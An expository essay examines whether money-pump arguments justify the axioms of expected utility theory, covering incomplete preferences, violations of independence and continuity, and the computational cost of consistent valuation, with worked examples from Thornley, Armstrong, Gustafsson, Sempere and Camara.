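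The method must give consistent answers, though. Suppose an agent closes its gaps between three options by tossing a separate coin for each pair. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so the agent has a one-in-four chance of becoming vulnerable to the pumps for cyclic preferences. A commenter on Thornley's post similarly argued that closing some gaps properly might take a hundred times as much thought, while closing them arbitrarily could make preferences intransitive. An agent with Thornley's policy avoids this work, but it has to remember at least the best option it has turned down. If it forgets, a trader can wait and then offer the egg for a dollar.

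### Hidden offers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on rationality and AI helped popularise such arguments, replied more directly. He said that whenever an agent cannot compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and he did not expect an agent with no preference to object. He wanted to use this step to establish completeness and then apply the complete class theorem. Under this theorem, if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, any policy that no other policy dominates must maximise expected utility for some assignment of probabilities.

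Yudkowsky is right about the agent that tosses coins, but an agent with no preference between two goods need not accept every swap. An agent with Thornley's policy might exchange the egg for the album, and would refuse only the swap that completes the losing cycle.

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows which offers will come later, but the agent doesn't need this knowledge if it can always keep what it has. Suppose that nothing it has turned down is better than what it has now, and the trader unexpectedly offers something it prefers. The policy would forbid the swap only if the agent had turned down something better than the new offer. By transitivity, that option would also be better than what the agent has now, which contradicts the assumption, so the agent can accept. If it keeps following its preferences and the policy, it will never hold something worse than an option it has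 turned down, including anything it had before. The trader therefore cannot cause a sure loss by revealing one offer at a time.

The guarantee fails if the agent cannot keep what it has. It might give up the egg for the album, lose the album unexpectedly, and have to choose between two things that are both worse than the egg. The policy would then forbid every option. Complete preferences would not have prevented this bad luck either.

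Transitivity matters more when the agent does not know which offers are coming. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It is offered a free choice between A and C, and takes C. The trader then offers B for a cent, and after that A for another cent. If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with A but has paid two cents, when it could have had A for free. Had it known about the offers, it would have taken A at the start. Without this knowledge, Thornley's policy saves the agent's money only by making it refuse B, even though it would rather pay a cent for B than keep C. So an agent that does not know what is coming can safely have gaps, but only if its strict preferences are transitive.

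### Several utility functions and a veto

An agent's preferences can have gaps and still have a great deal of structure. The economist Robert Aumann, who studied such agents in 1962, gave the example of someone who prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee. They prefer a lottery between tea and coffee to a sure cup of cocoa if tea is likely enough, and they prefer the cocoa if coffee is likely enough. But there may be a range of probabilities in between where they cannot rank the two, rather than an exact probability at which they switch.

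Two utility functions can represent the drinker's preferences. Both give coffee 0 and tea 1, but one gives cocoa 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6. A lottery that gives tea with probability p and otherwise coffee has an expected utility of p on both functions. The drinker prefers the lottery to cocoa if its expected utility is higher on both functions, which requires p to be more than 0.6, and prefers cocoa if p is less than 0.4. At p = 0.5, the lottery is better than cocoa on one function and worse on the other. The same is true at p = 0.51, so this is a gap in the ranking rather than a tie, which the extra chance of tea would have broken.

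Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can still agree with all of an agent's strict preferences. A function that gives cocoa 0.5 does so here, but it also ranks the cocoa against lotteries that the drinker cannot compare with it. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to represent the missing comparisons as well. If preferences satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every function in the set. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, obtained a related result for agents whose probabilities are also subjective. Without completeness, a standard set of axioms yields a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose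 ways to measure how incomplete an agent's preferences are, separately for its tastes and its beliefs.

Such an agent could accept a swap only when every utility function in its set ranks the new option higher. This veto rule protects it from money pumps without memory or foresight. Every swap it accepts raises all its utilities, so no series of swaps can return it to its starting option or leave it with a worse one.

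The AI researcher John Wentworth's 2019 post *Why Subagents?* compared such an agent to a committee in which each member maximises its own utility and can veto any trade. His main example was a financial market. He argued that no one can pump a market of utility-maximising traders, even though the market as a whole has no utility function.

Wentworth later decided that the veto has a cost. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that the two of them have to share a pizza. Their utilities include these:

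| Pizza | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. We cannot treat these disagreements as ties. If mushroom were exactly as good as anchovy, and anchovy as good as pepperoni, then mushroom would be as good as pepperoni.

Suppose they have a mushroom pizza and can trade it for anchovy, which they could then trade for pepperoni. Wentworth vetoes the anchovy, so they lose nothing they already had but miss out on the pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

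Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a contract in which each gives up some vetoes. Wentworth stops blocking swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell stops blocking swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common, they accept it only some of the time, at random, to balance the two. As an invented example, suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If Wentworth always gives way and Lorell gives way half the time, they can expect 60 evenings of anchovy and 30 of pepperoni, instead of 60 of anchovy and 30 of mushroom. Wentworth's total utility rises from 120 to 150 and Lorell's from 210 to 240.

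They claim that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. If so, an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to complete them, even if no one can money-pump it.

Thornley replied that the veto rule is at fault, not the gaps in the agent's preferences. He proposed the Caprice Rule instead, under which an agent avoids any series of trades if another available series is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on one. It may choose freely among the rest. If the agent knows that an offer of pepperoni will follow the anchovy, it will make at least the first swap and so avoid being left with mushroom. If it doesn't know the offer is coming, it misses the pepperoni only in the sense that people miss a lottery win by not buying the right ticket.

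Wentworth answered that an agent may plan ahead without knowing exactly which offers it will get. Thornley replied by treating the choice of anchovy as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance that the agent will later be offered pepperoni, and it would accept with probability p, then taking the anchovy gives it a 0.5p chance of ending up with pepperoni and otherwise leaves it with anchovy. If the agent cannot rank this lottery against the mushroom, neither choice is dominated.

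This works for a single decision, but not always for a series of them. In the invented example, refusing the swap on any one evening is not dominated, because one of the two men prefers the pizza they already have, but refusing on all 90 evenings is worse for both of them than the contract. To avoid missing such gains, the agent has to apply the Caprice Rule to its policy for the whole period. If it can also randomise, the geometry of convex sets implies that any policy it then chooses will maximise some weighted sum of its utilities. The contract, for example, maximises the sum in which Lorell's utility counts twice as much as Wentworth's. Wentworth and Lorell are largely right that an agent that knows how often it will get each offer, and misses no such gain, will behave like a utility maximiser for that period.

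The gain from committing in advance depends on the circumstances, and Thornley gives a case in which it is zero. An agent chooses between the egg and the album without knowing which offers will follow. There is a 50% chance that choosing the album would lead to an offer of a better egg, and a 50% chance that choosing the egg would lead to an offer of a better album. If the agent takes the egg with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement on what it took is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the chances were 60% and 40%, committing to the album would reduce this to 0.4. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their contract may also fail if the parties have different beliefs about future offers. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the contract needs repeated and reversible trades, since neither man would agree to die so that the other could live.

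Wentworth and Lorell suggest that someone could earn money by arranging these contracts in real markets and taking a share of the gains. If such gains remain unclaimed, that may be because the contracts would cost more to design and negotiate than they would bring in.

### Acting as if the preferences were complete

Another reply to Thornley is that an agent with a good memory gradually completes its preferences. Once it has traded the egg for the album, it refuses to trade the album for the egg with a dollar less, just as it would if it preferred the album. Thornley agrees that this can happen, but only after the agent has faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

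Petersen, who calls this effect trammelling, argues that an arbitrary choice does not create a preference. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it might still choose the water next time. Petersen also considers an agent that gets offers it had never thought of. If these offers contain no new options, its choices remain as arbitrary as before. If they do, trammelling is still limited as long as preference and comparability are both transitive. Suppose the agent can rank any two offers of the egg plus some money, and any two offers of the album plus some money, but cannot rank an egg offer against an album offer. It will learn to reject the inferior offers of each kind, but its choice between the best egg offer and the best album offer will stay arbitrary however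 many offers it gets.

Wentworth objected in the discussion of Petersen's post that this only moves the completion to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences to match. Petersen replied that the agent's choices on different occasions would show otherwise. An agent offered the egg, the egg with an extra dollar, and the album might take the album today and the egg with the dollar tomorrow. It therefore has no strict preference for the album. It is not indifferent either, since adding a further dollar to one option would not settle its choice.

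Wentworth is right that, within a single series of trades, an agent that avoids dominated outcomes acts as if it maximises some utility function, even if an arbitrary choice determined which one. Petersen is right that its choices across separate series need not fit any single function. In either case, complete preferences would give the agent no extra protection against money pumps. Any difference in wealth between it and an agent with complete preferences would have to come from forgone gains or from differences in the resources each agent uses for ranking, planning and remembering.

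## Independence: exploitation through lotteries

An agent with complete and transitive preferences can rank every lottery. If the preferences are also suitably continuous, we can give each lottery a score that fits the ranking. The score need not be an expected utility, because completeness and transitivity do not settle how it depends on the lottery's probabilities. Independence settles this by making each outcome count in proportion to its probability.

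Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. The second pair of options is the first pair with an added one-in-three chance of getting nothing, so independence requires them to rank both pairs the same way.

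No utility function fits his choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > ½u($3m). The second requires ⅓u($3m) > ⅔u($1m), so u($1m) < ½u($3m).

But a single score can produce both choices. Suppose he values $1 million at 1 and $3 million at 2, and multiplies these values by weights that differ from the probabilities: 0.35 for a one-in-three chance, 0.45 for one in two, 0.55 for two in three, and 1 for certainty. The sure million scores 1 and the even chance of $3 million scores 0.9, so he prefers the sure million. The one-in-three chance of $3 million scores 0.7 and the two-in-three chance of $1 million scores 0.55, so he prefers the chance of $3 million. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, uses weights of this kind. Anyone who ranks lotteries by a single score has complete and transitive preferences, so money pumps that exploit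 cyclic or incomplete preferences do not work on him.

### Strong and weak pumps

In *Money pumping* (2009), Stuart Armstrong worked out which violations of the axioms lead to which kinds of exploitation. He counts a series of trades as a pump if the agent likes each trade at least as much as refusing it, and strictly prefers at least one trade to refusing it, which the trader can charge for.

A strong pump returns both parties to what they held at the start before any of their lotteries is resolved, so the trader can repeat it immediately, as the dean could with the job candidate. A weak pump returns the agent to where it would have been without trading, apart from the fees, but a lottery may have been resolved along the way. In that case, the trader has to wait until the agent holds another suitable lottery.

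Armstrong assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, continuous and consistent, in the sense that they reverse only when conditions objectively differ. He then proves two results:

- The agent is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive.
- If its preferences are transitive, it is immune to weak pumps if and only if they satisfy independence.

A strong pump leads an agent through a cycle of options, each of which the agent considers at least as good as the one before, and at least one of which it considers strictly better. Transitivity rules out such cycles, and an agent whose preferences are complete but not transitive always has one.

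For weak pumps, Armstrong restates independence as a condition on plans for a draw: if pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)D, then A ≻ B or C ≻ D. A plan that is better overall must therefore be better for at least one result of the draw. If an agent that satisfies this condition accepts a strict improvement before the draw, then for at least one result it will hold something better than it would have had without trading, and it will refuse a later trade that takes it back down. The trader therefore cannot be certain of a profit. An agent that breaks the condition sometimes prefers a plan that isn't better for either result. The trader can sell it that plan before the draw and reverse the exchange afterwards. Armstrong added, after a discussion with a reader, that this half of the proof does not require continuity.

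### A contract before the draw

This scheme works on the man in Gustafsson's example. Suppose he holds a ticket that pays $1 million if a die shows 1 to 4 and nothing if it shows 5 or 6. Before the roll, a trader offers him a binding contract for $100. If the ticket wins, the trader will take the million and give him a coin toss for $3 million. The contract turns his two-in-three chance of $1 million into a one-in-three chance of $3 million, which he prefers, so he signs.

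If the ticket wins, he holds the coin toss. The trader offers to take it back and return the million for another $100. He prefers a sure million to an even chance of $3 million, so he accepts.

| Die | Without trading | With the trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | $1 million | $1 million less $200 |
| 5 or 6 | Nothing | A loss of $100 |

He is worse off whatever the die shows, by about $167 on average. The pump is weak because the trader cannot repeat it until the man has another such ticket.

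If the man might refuse to swap back, the trader risks giving up a coin toss worth $1.5 million on average for only $1 million. With $100 fees, one refusal in about 2,000 winning rolls would wipe out the trader's profit. He could tolerate more refusals if he charged more, but he can't charge more than each swap is worth to the man.

### Risks already borne

The scheme depends on the man still preferring the sure million after the die has landed. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that he might prefer the million to the coin toss when no die roll comes first, but prefer the toss after a winning roll, when it completes a gamble he liked as a whole. He would then refuse to swap back, and the trader would bear the cost. The commenter argued that an agent that breaks independence has to change its preferences in this way as events occur, or it will be inconsistent over time. Armstrong's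 consistency assumption does not obviously exclude this, since the die having landed is an objective difference in the man's situation.

Armstrong told another critic that people whose preferences change for no valid reason are completely open to pumping. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that having borne a risk is a valid reason. In his view, a person has consumed a risk that they bore but that did not come about, and it can still be relevant to their later choices. If the man's preferences after the roll take account of the one-in-three risk he ran, they will agree with his preferences before it.

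In Machina's best-known example, a mother can give a treat to only one of her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between them but would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, which seems reasonable. If she considered only what was still possible, she would face the same choice as before and want to toss again, and a trader could charge her for every toss. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that the debate about inconsistency over time has mostly concerned aversion to risk and ambiguity, though similar considerations apply to preferences for fairness.

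Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but denies that she breaks independence. She cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Elliott Thornley argued similarly, in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, that if missing an almost certain million would be especially disappointing, then getting nothing after a near-certainty is a different outcome from getting nothing after a long shot. The post's author replied that redescribing outcomes this way would leave the axiom empty, a worry that also arose for transitivity.

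The mother refuses to pay for a second toss under either description, and only what she does affects the trader. But the man with the ticket may not have her excuse, because if he cares only about money, it is harder to see why a risk that is now over should make him prefer a coin toss to a million dollars. Gustafsson's objection that honouring old plans resembles honouring a sunk cost seems to apply here. One answer, from *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), is that if an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what it ultimately wants, and not just a guide to getting good outcomes, we cannot use its choices over time to show that it is irrational.

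### Looking ahead

Armstrong concedes that someone who violates independence can also protect himself by foresight. If the man knows that he will swap back after a winning roll, he can see that he would pay the fees and gain nothing, and refuse the contract. Armstrong says that in situations like this, a violator can behave as if he satisfied independence.

Gustafsson, however, describes a pump that works on people who look ahead. Suppose the man starts with the lottery he prefers, in which a die showing 1 to 4 gives him a coin toss for $3 million. He knows that if he gets the toss, the trader will offer him a sure $1 million for it and he will accept. His one-in-three chance of $3 million therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which he likes less. So when, before the roll, the trader offers to go away for $100, he pays. He could have kept his original lottery for free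 by refusing both offers.

A similar pump works on the preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Gustafsson imagines an agent with these preferences that gets the 11% chance of $1 million if a fair coin lands heads and the lottery with the 1% chance of nothing if it lands tails. Either way, the agent would then pay, say, two cents to swap its lottery for the option it prefers in that pair. Yet the overall odds are the same with or without the swaps: a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. An agent that foresees the swaps will therefore pay one cent before the toss to avoid paying two cents after it.

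Both pumps fail against someone who sticks to a plan, or whose preferences after the draw agree with the plan, as Machina recommends. *On The Independence Axiom* explains this with a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. He showed that agents must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and base each choice only on what is still possible. An agent that carries out its plans but also considers what might have happened can break independence without being exploited. The post originally said the same of agents with foresight, but its author accepted a correction from Thornley.

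### Green's version

Economists often said that anyone who broke independence could be led to "make book against himself", though apparently nobody had published the argument. Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, worked out when the argument holds. He assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and continuous, and that it always prefers better odds of more money. An outsider who knows these preferences can split the agent's risk into stages and offer to replace the remaining risk at each stage.

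Green proves that if the agent violates independence, there is some starting gamble that lets the outsider profit without risking a loss, provided he can observe how that gamble turns out. If he can't, he can still leave the agent with worse odds overall, but he may lose money in individual cases.

An agent that starts with a fixed sum of money is safer. Green shows that the outsider can lead it to worse odds only if it sometimes prefers a mixture of two lotteries to either of them, much as the mother prefers a coin toss to choosing either child. Other agents that violate independence are vulnerable only when they hold particular gambles, and Green accepts that we cannot dismiss their preferences for this vulnerability unless we have reason to think they actually face such gambles. His proof also assumes that the agent ranks lotteries the same way before and after a draw, so Machina's reply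 applies to it too.

### Continuity

The case for continuity is weaker still, because an agent can violate this axiom without being open to a sure loss. Suppose the person who would accept no risk of sudden death for a second candy bar holds a lottery that almost certainly gives her two bars but otherwise kills her. She would pay a fixed sum, say a dollar, to get the two bars for certain, even if the risk of death were one in a trillion. Gustafsson considers this almost a money pump, but the dollar buys her the removal of a risk she cares about.

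Gustafsson acknowledges that some agents of this kind cannot be pumped for a sure loss. One example is an agent that always minimises its chance of the worst outcome and considers the next worst only to break ties. It satisfies the other three axioms. This agent is not exploitable, but a trader who could remove tiny risks of death, one after another, could charge it everything it had.

### "Bad for your wealth"

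Armstrong's summary, that alternatives to expected utility are "bad for your wealth", goes well beyond his theorem. He proves that for every violation of independence there is some lottery and some series of trades that would cost a short-sighted agent money, provided its preferences stay the same after the lottery is drawn. He does not show that people often hold such lotteries, or often meet traders who know their preferences well enough to design those trades.

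In the comments, Armstrong noted that violators are only moderately exploited, and took this as a sign that real decision rules come close to maximising expected utility when people keep trying to pump them. But losses would also be moderate if suitable lotteries or capable traders were rare. Armstrong allowed that a trader who charges to remove uncertainty may be providing a real service to someone who is nervous about it, though he said that most people feel they have been pumped afterwards.

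The theorem also compares the agent only with itself had it not traded, so we can learn little from it about whether a utility-maximising agent would be richer. Suppose that the man and a cautious utility maximiser each choose between a two-in-three chance of $1 million and a one-in-three chance of $3 million. The maximiser, who also prefers a sure million to an even chance of $3 million, must take the first lottery to be consistent, and wins about $667,000 on average. The man takes the second and wins $1 million on average. If a trader then made him swap back for $200 in total fees, his average would fall to about $167 below the maximiser's, but a trader would have to exploit him almost every time to make him poorer on average than the maximiser. A bolder maximiser, who takes the chance of $3 million in both of Gustafsson's choices, would win more on average than either of them.

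## What consistent expected-value calculation costs

The money-pump arguments leave out the resources an agent needs to avoid the pumps. Nuño Sempere, who has worked on ways of estimating value, objected to this in 2023 in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*. He quoted the researcher Katja Grace's claim that agents that do not maximise expected utility, using consistent scores for all outcomes, will make worse choices by their own standards, "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". He also quoted Armstrong's inference that alternatives to maximising expected utility are "bad for your wealth" because they are open to money pumps.

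Sempere called Grace's claim false because it ignores the effort that maximising takes. He said that consistent scores take a lot of work and are hard to produce reliably, and that the people he polls give inconsistent ones. He also said that Armstrong's conclusion does not follow, since maximising expected value can take more effort than the shortcuts it would replace. Sempere now barely bothers with such estimates for individuals. He still makes them for large projects and organisations, but takes shortcuts even there.

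Another participant replied that Grace had already allowed for this objection by mentioning situations that may not arise. This is a good defence of Grace, because however many resources calculation uses, some possible pump would take more, such as the ruinous one for cyclic preferences. But Armstrong's sentence about wealth has no such qualification. When a commenter on *Money pumping* complained that people are not mathematical oracles, Armstrong answered that he had left such limits out on purpose, to get rigorous results first and add the complications later. Sempere objects that the sentence about wealth needs those complications.

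An agent that calculates expected values has to find out how much it values each outcome, compute which option is best, and check that its judgements are consistent. These three tasks can take very different amounts of effort.

### Finding the values

Sempere's complaint about polling came from experience. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to value 15 documents, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours with an app that showed two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app used merge sort, which ranks 15 documents with at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons and infers the rest by transitivity, so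 nobody could report a cycle.

The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, but one valued the best document at about 100,000 times the worst, and another at about 4 trillion times. They also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin valued document M at twice L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J, which makes M worth 400 times J, but when asked directly he said 33 times. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent and generally was, but Sempere also reports a pair of documents whose ratio was 10 by one set of comparisons and 50,000 by another.

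Someone who values goods at inconsistent ratios can be exploited if the goods come in quantities. A person trading four goods at Yagudin's ratios would swap 400 units of J for 200 of K, the 200 of K for two of L, the two of L for one of M, and the one of M for 33 of J. Each swap looks fair, but they end up with 367 fewer units of J. Nobody trades research documents this way, though a funder that buys several kinds of research comes closer to it.

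*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) reports a second experiment, in which six researchers valued nine grants made by a large charitable funder and could this time give ranges instead of single numbers. Most used two methods: the app, and a tree in which they compared each grant with a reference grant and the reference grants with a year of one leading researcher's work. In many cases, the same person's two 90% ranges for the same grant did not overlap. After an hour's discussion, the group's ranges mostly did overlap. Sempere treats this as weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure could also have produced it, and one researcher's range for one grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000, wide enough to overlap with almost any other range.

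The whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or about 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. If an hour of this work costs $100 (an invented figure), valuing a $400,000 grant costs $260 to $490, about 0.1% of the grant. The same effort on a $200 purchase would cost more than the purchase itself. This fits Sempere's practice of estimating value for large projects but not for small ones.

The hours of work produced rough answers. For one grant, to an AI governance research centre, Sempere also tried multiplying the probabilities of the steps by which the grant might reduce the risk of human extinction. With single numbers, he got a reduction of 0.081%. When he replaced the numbers with ranges and revised one of them, he got 0.52%, about six times as much. But the single numbers he lists give about 0.16%, so even a short calculation can contain arithmetic errors.

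These were quick estimates, and Sempere thinks the researchers would have been more consistent with more time. One of them, Linch Zhang, commented that intuition is little help in valuing research one hasn't thought about deeply, because so much depends on whether a very specific consequence followed. The experiments support Sempere's claim that good value estimates take a lot of work, but they don't show that a shortcut would have chosen better grants, because nobody knows the true values.

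### Why consistency alone is cheap

An agent can be perfectly consistent with almost no computation if its rankings don't have to be accurate. It can rank 150 options by giving each one a number. Because numbers have a single order, the ranking is complete and transitive without any checking. If the agent gives the numbers to prizes and weights them by probability, it also satisfies the other two axioms.

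Judging each pair of the 150 options separately takes 150 × 149 / 2 = 11,175 judgements, which are not guaranteed to be transitive. Making the judgements takes more work than checking them. If there are no ties, they are transitive exactly when no two options win the same number of comparisons. The flats that someone compares on rent, size and location fail this test because each beats one other flat. Merge sort would need at most 945 judgements for the 150 options, but it avoids cycles only by skipping the comparisons that could reveal them.

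Inconsistent ratios are also easy to repair. One commenter on Sempere's first experiment suggested placing the documents on a logarithmic scale so that the gaps match the stated ratios as closely as possible. Applied to Yagudin's four ratios alone, this method makes M worth about 62 times J. Sempere's method takes the geometric mean of the different routes, √(400 × 33), which gives about 115. Someone who adopted either set of values would be safe from the trader who turned 400 units of J into 33. Consistency is no reason to choose 62 over 115, and both are badly wrong if the true ratio is 400.

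In an extreme case, an agent could rank everything alphabetically by name. No series of trades could leave it with a sure loss by that ranking, but it would trade a yacht for an acorn. If it really cares about money, following this consistent ranking has made it poorer. People who make their preferences fit the axioms can have a milder form of the same problem, because they may have to give up something they care about, and that can be worse than occasionally being money-pumped.

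More calculation can make an agent's estimate worse if it leaves out relevant considerations. Suppose the considerations for and against an option add up to 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which totals about 0.69. An agent that stops after the first term estimates 1. If a salesman then supplies the next three favourable terms and no unfavourable ones, the agent's estimate rises to 1 + ⅓ + ⅕ + ⅐, or about 1.68, which is further from the true total. Someone who controls which considerations the agent hears can therefore profit from the extra calculation.

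### Choosing many things at once

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which defends the view that sensible choices imply a utility function, concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. An agent can make decisions one at a time if they do not affect one another's value. But the value of one choice often depends on others, and the agent may then have to search through combinations of choices. Thirty yes-or-no decisions have about a billion combinations, and each extra decision doubles that number.

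*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) works out what this implies for an agent that satisfies the axioms. Camara calls choices tractable if a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can make them in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the options' description. For 50 decisions, a polynomial-time method might take 50² steps, or 2,500, while an exponential-time method might take 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. The standard is generous because it excludes only choices that computer scientists think no algorithm can make in a reasonable time.

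Suppose an investor has to choose among risky assets, and a dollar is worth the same to her whichever asset it comes from. Assuming the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that many important search problems have no efficient solution, Camara proves that she can maximise expected utility tractably only if her utility is a sum with a separate term for each asset:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

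Here xᵢ is the income from asset i. An investor with this utility function chooses each asset without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If she cares only about her total income, every extra dollar must be worth the same to her for the function to have this form. She therefore cannot be risk-averse, although most investors are.

The condition is looser when the components are not interchangeable. Someone choosing a place to live, a winter coat and sunscreen can plan the coat and sunscreen for each possible location and then choose the location. Camara shows, under a stronger conjecture, that tractable maximisers can handle some such connections between decisions, but only if there are not too many.

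An agent whose real objective is too hard to maximise can still satisfy the axioms by maximising something easier. But Camara proves that, for many objectives, no tractable rule that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result as the number of decisions grows. A simple rule that breaks the axioms guarantees at least half. Camara calls this a trilemma, because a rule can have any two of tractability, consistency with the axioms, and a guaranteed share of the best result, but not all three.

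The simple rule, called a greedy algorithm, makes the decisions in order, taking account of earlier choices and treating later ones as though they would bring nothing. The guarantee holds only if having more is never worse and an extra gain is worth no more to an agent that has a lot than to one that has little.

An example adapted from Camara's proof shows the difference. An investor's objective is the square root of her total income, so she dislikes risk. There are 100 equally likely states of the economy, and she has 98 decisions to make. Each decision is between a solo asset, which pays $1 in one state where no other asset pays, and a shared asset, which pays $1 in each of the last two states.

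| Method | Assets chosen | Average square root of income | Average income | Chance of no income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision separately | 98 shared | 0.20 | $1.96 | 98% |
| Greedy | 1 shared, 97 solo | 0.99 | $0.99 | 1% |

Every shared asset looks better when considered separately, because it is twice as likely to pay as a solo asset. The greedy investor takes one shared asset, but a second would add only √2 − 1, or about 0.41, in each of two states, while a solo asset would add 1 in one state. She takes solo assets from then on and does about five times as well by her own objective. But the investor who considers each asset separately has almost twice as much money on average, because she gets $98 in 2% of cases. The greedy rule is better for avoiding ending up with nothing, but worse for maximising average wealth.

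The greedy rule breaks the continuity axiom by giving absolute priority to its earlier decisions, but this does not necessarily make it exploitable. Camara notes that other good rules break the axioms more seriously. One runs both the greedy rule and a rule that satisfies the axioms, then takes the better result, so its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. Another chooses partly at random and guarantees about 63% of the best result when the objective is the highest single payoff. His theorem shows that obeying the axioms can lead to worse results, but it does not measure how much a trader could take from an agent using these rules.

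The theorem also concerns the worst case, and real problems may be easier. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers a method that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. He agrees that it would be reasonable to stop after a minute and accept a worse choice in the hard cases, but someone who did this would violate the axioms, which require the best choice every time. He answers the objection that people are not Turing machines by arguing that anyone who could make these choices efficiently could also solve problems that have defeated computer scientists. The theorem would matter less to someone with ten binary decisions to make, who can compare all 1,024 combinations.

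### Treating thought as an expense

The usual reply to objections like Sempere's is that an agent should account for the time and effort of thinking. It should choose the decision procedure with the highest expected utility after subtracting the disutility of using it, and that procedure may be a quick rule. The statistician I. J. Good called this type II rationality, to distinguish it from maximising expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort.

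The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass built this into a formal theory in which an agent chooses an algorithm, and its utility depends on the resources the algorithm uses as well as its output. In one of their examples, you see a large number and can say whether it is prime. You win $2 if you are right and lose $1,000 if you are wrong, but you can decline to answer and take $1. If working out the answer took no effort, you should always do it. But for a number with hundreds of digits, most people would sensibly take the dollar.

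Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who studied the problem in artificial intelligence, asked when an agent should think further and when it should act. Let V(a) be the agent's present estimate of the expected utility of option a, and V′(a) its estimate after some further computation that costs c. If the agent does not expect the computation to raise or lower its estimates on average, the net value of the computation is:

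E[max V′(a)] − max V(a) − c

The first term is the value of the option that will look best after the computation, averaged over its possible results. The second is the value of the option that looks best now. Suppose you think one insurance policy is worth $100 to you and another $90. If you read the small print for half an hour, you would learn that the second is really worth either $130 or $50, with equal probability. You would then choose a policy worth $130 half the time and one worth $100 the other half, an average of $115. Reading the small print is worthwhile if you value half an hour of your time at less than $15. If you could only learn that the second policy was worth $95 or $85, reading would never change your choice, so it would be worth nothing.

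The same formula applies to checking one's preferences for consistency. A check is worthwhile only if it might change what the agent does and its average benefit outweighs the resources it uses. An agent that follows the formula would leave some inconsistencies in place.

The reply therefore defends maximisation by giving up the claim that Sempere attacked. The best procedure may produce choices that break the axioms, and a trader who finds the right series of offers can then take money from an agent that uses it. Such an agent maximises expected utility in Good's sense but need not do so in the theorem's sense, because its choices may not fit any function of the outcomes alone. Counting the effort of choosing as part of each outcome could produce a function that fits, but if outcomes can be redescribed that freely, the axioms would again rule nothing out.

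### Deciding how to decide

Deciding whether to think further also takes thought. If you spend 20 minutes estimating whether the small print is worth half an hour, you have used up most of the time you could save by not reading it. You could first ask whether the estimate is worth making, but answering that also takes thought. The economist John Conlisk described this regress in symbols. If P is the original problem, let F(P) be the problem of solving P when the effort of deliberation is taken into account. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which gives F(F(P)), and so on. At some point, the agent has to use a method that it has not shown to be optimal.

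Barton Lipman, another economist, argued in 1991 that the regress can, in theory, still lead to a well-defined choice, even when an agent is uncertain about how to decide, and about how to decide how to decide, and so on. His model shows that we can describe such an agent coherently, but a real agent may not be able to find that choice with a reasonable amount of time and computation.

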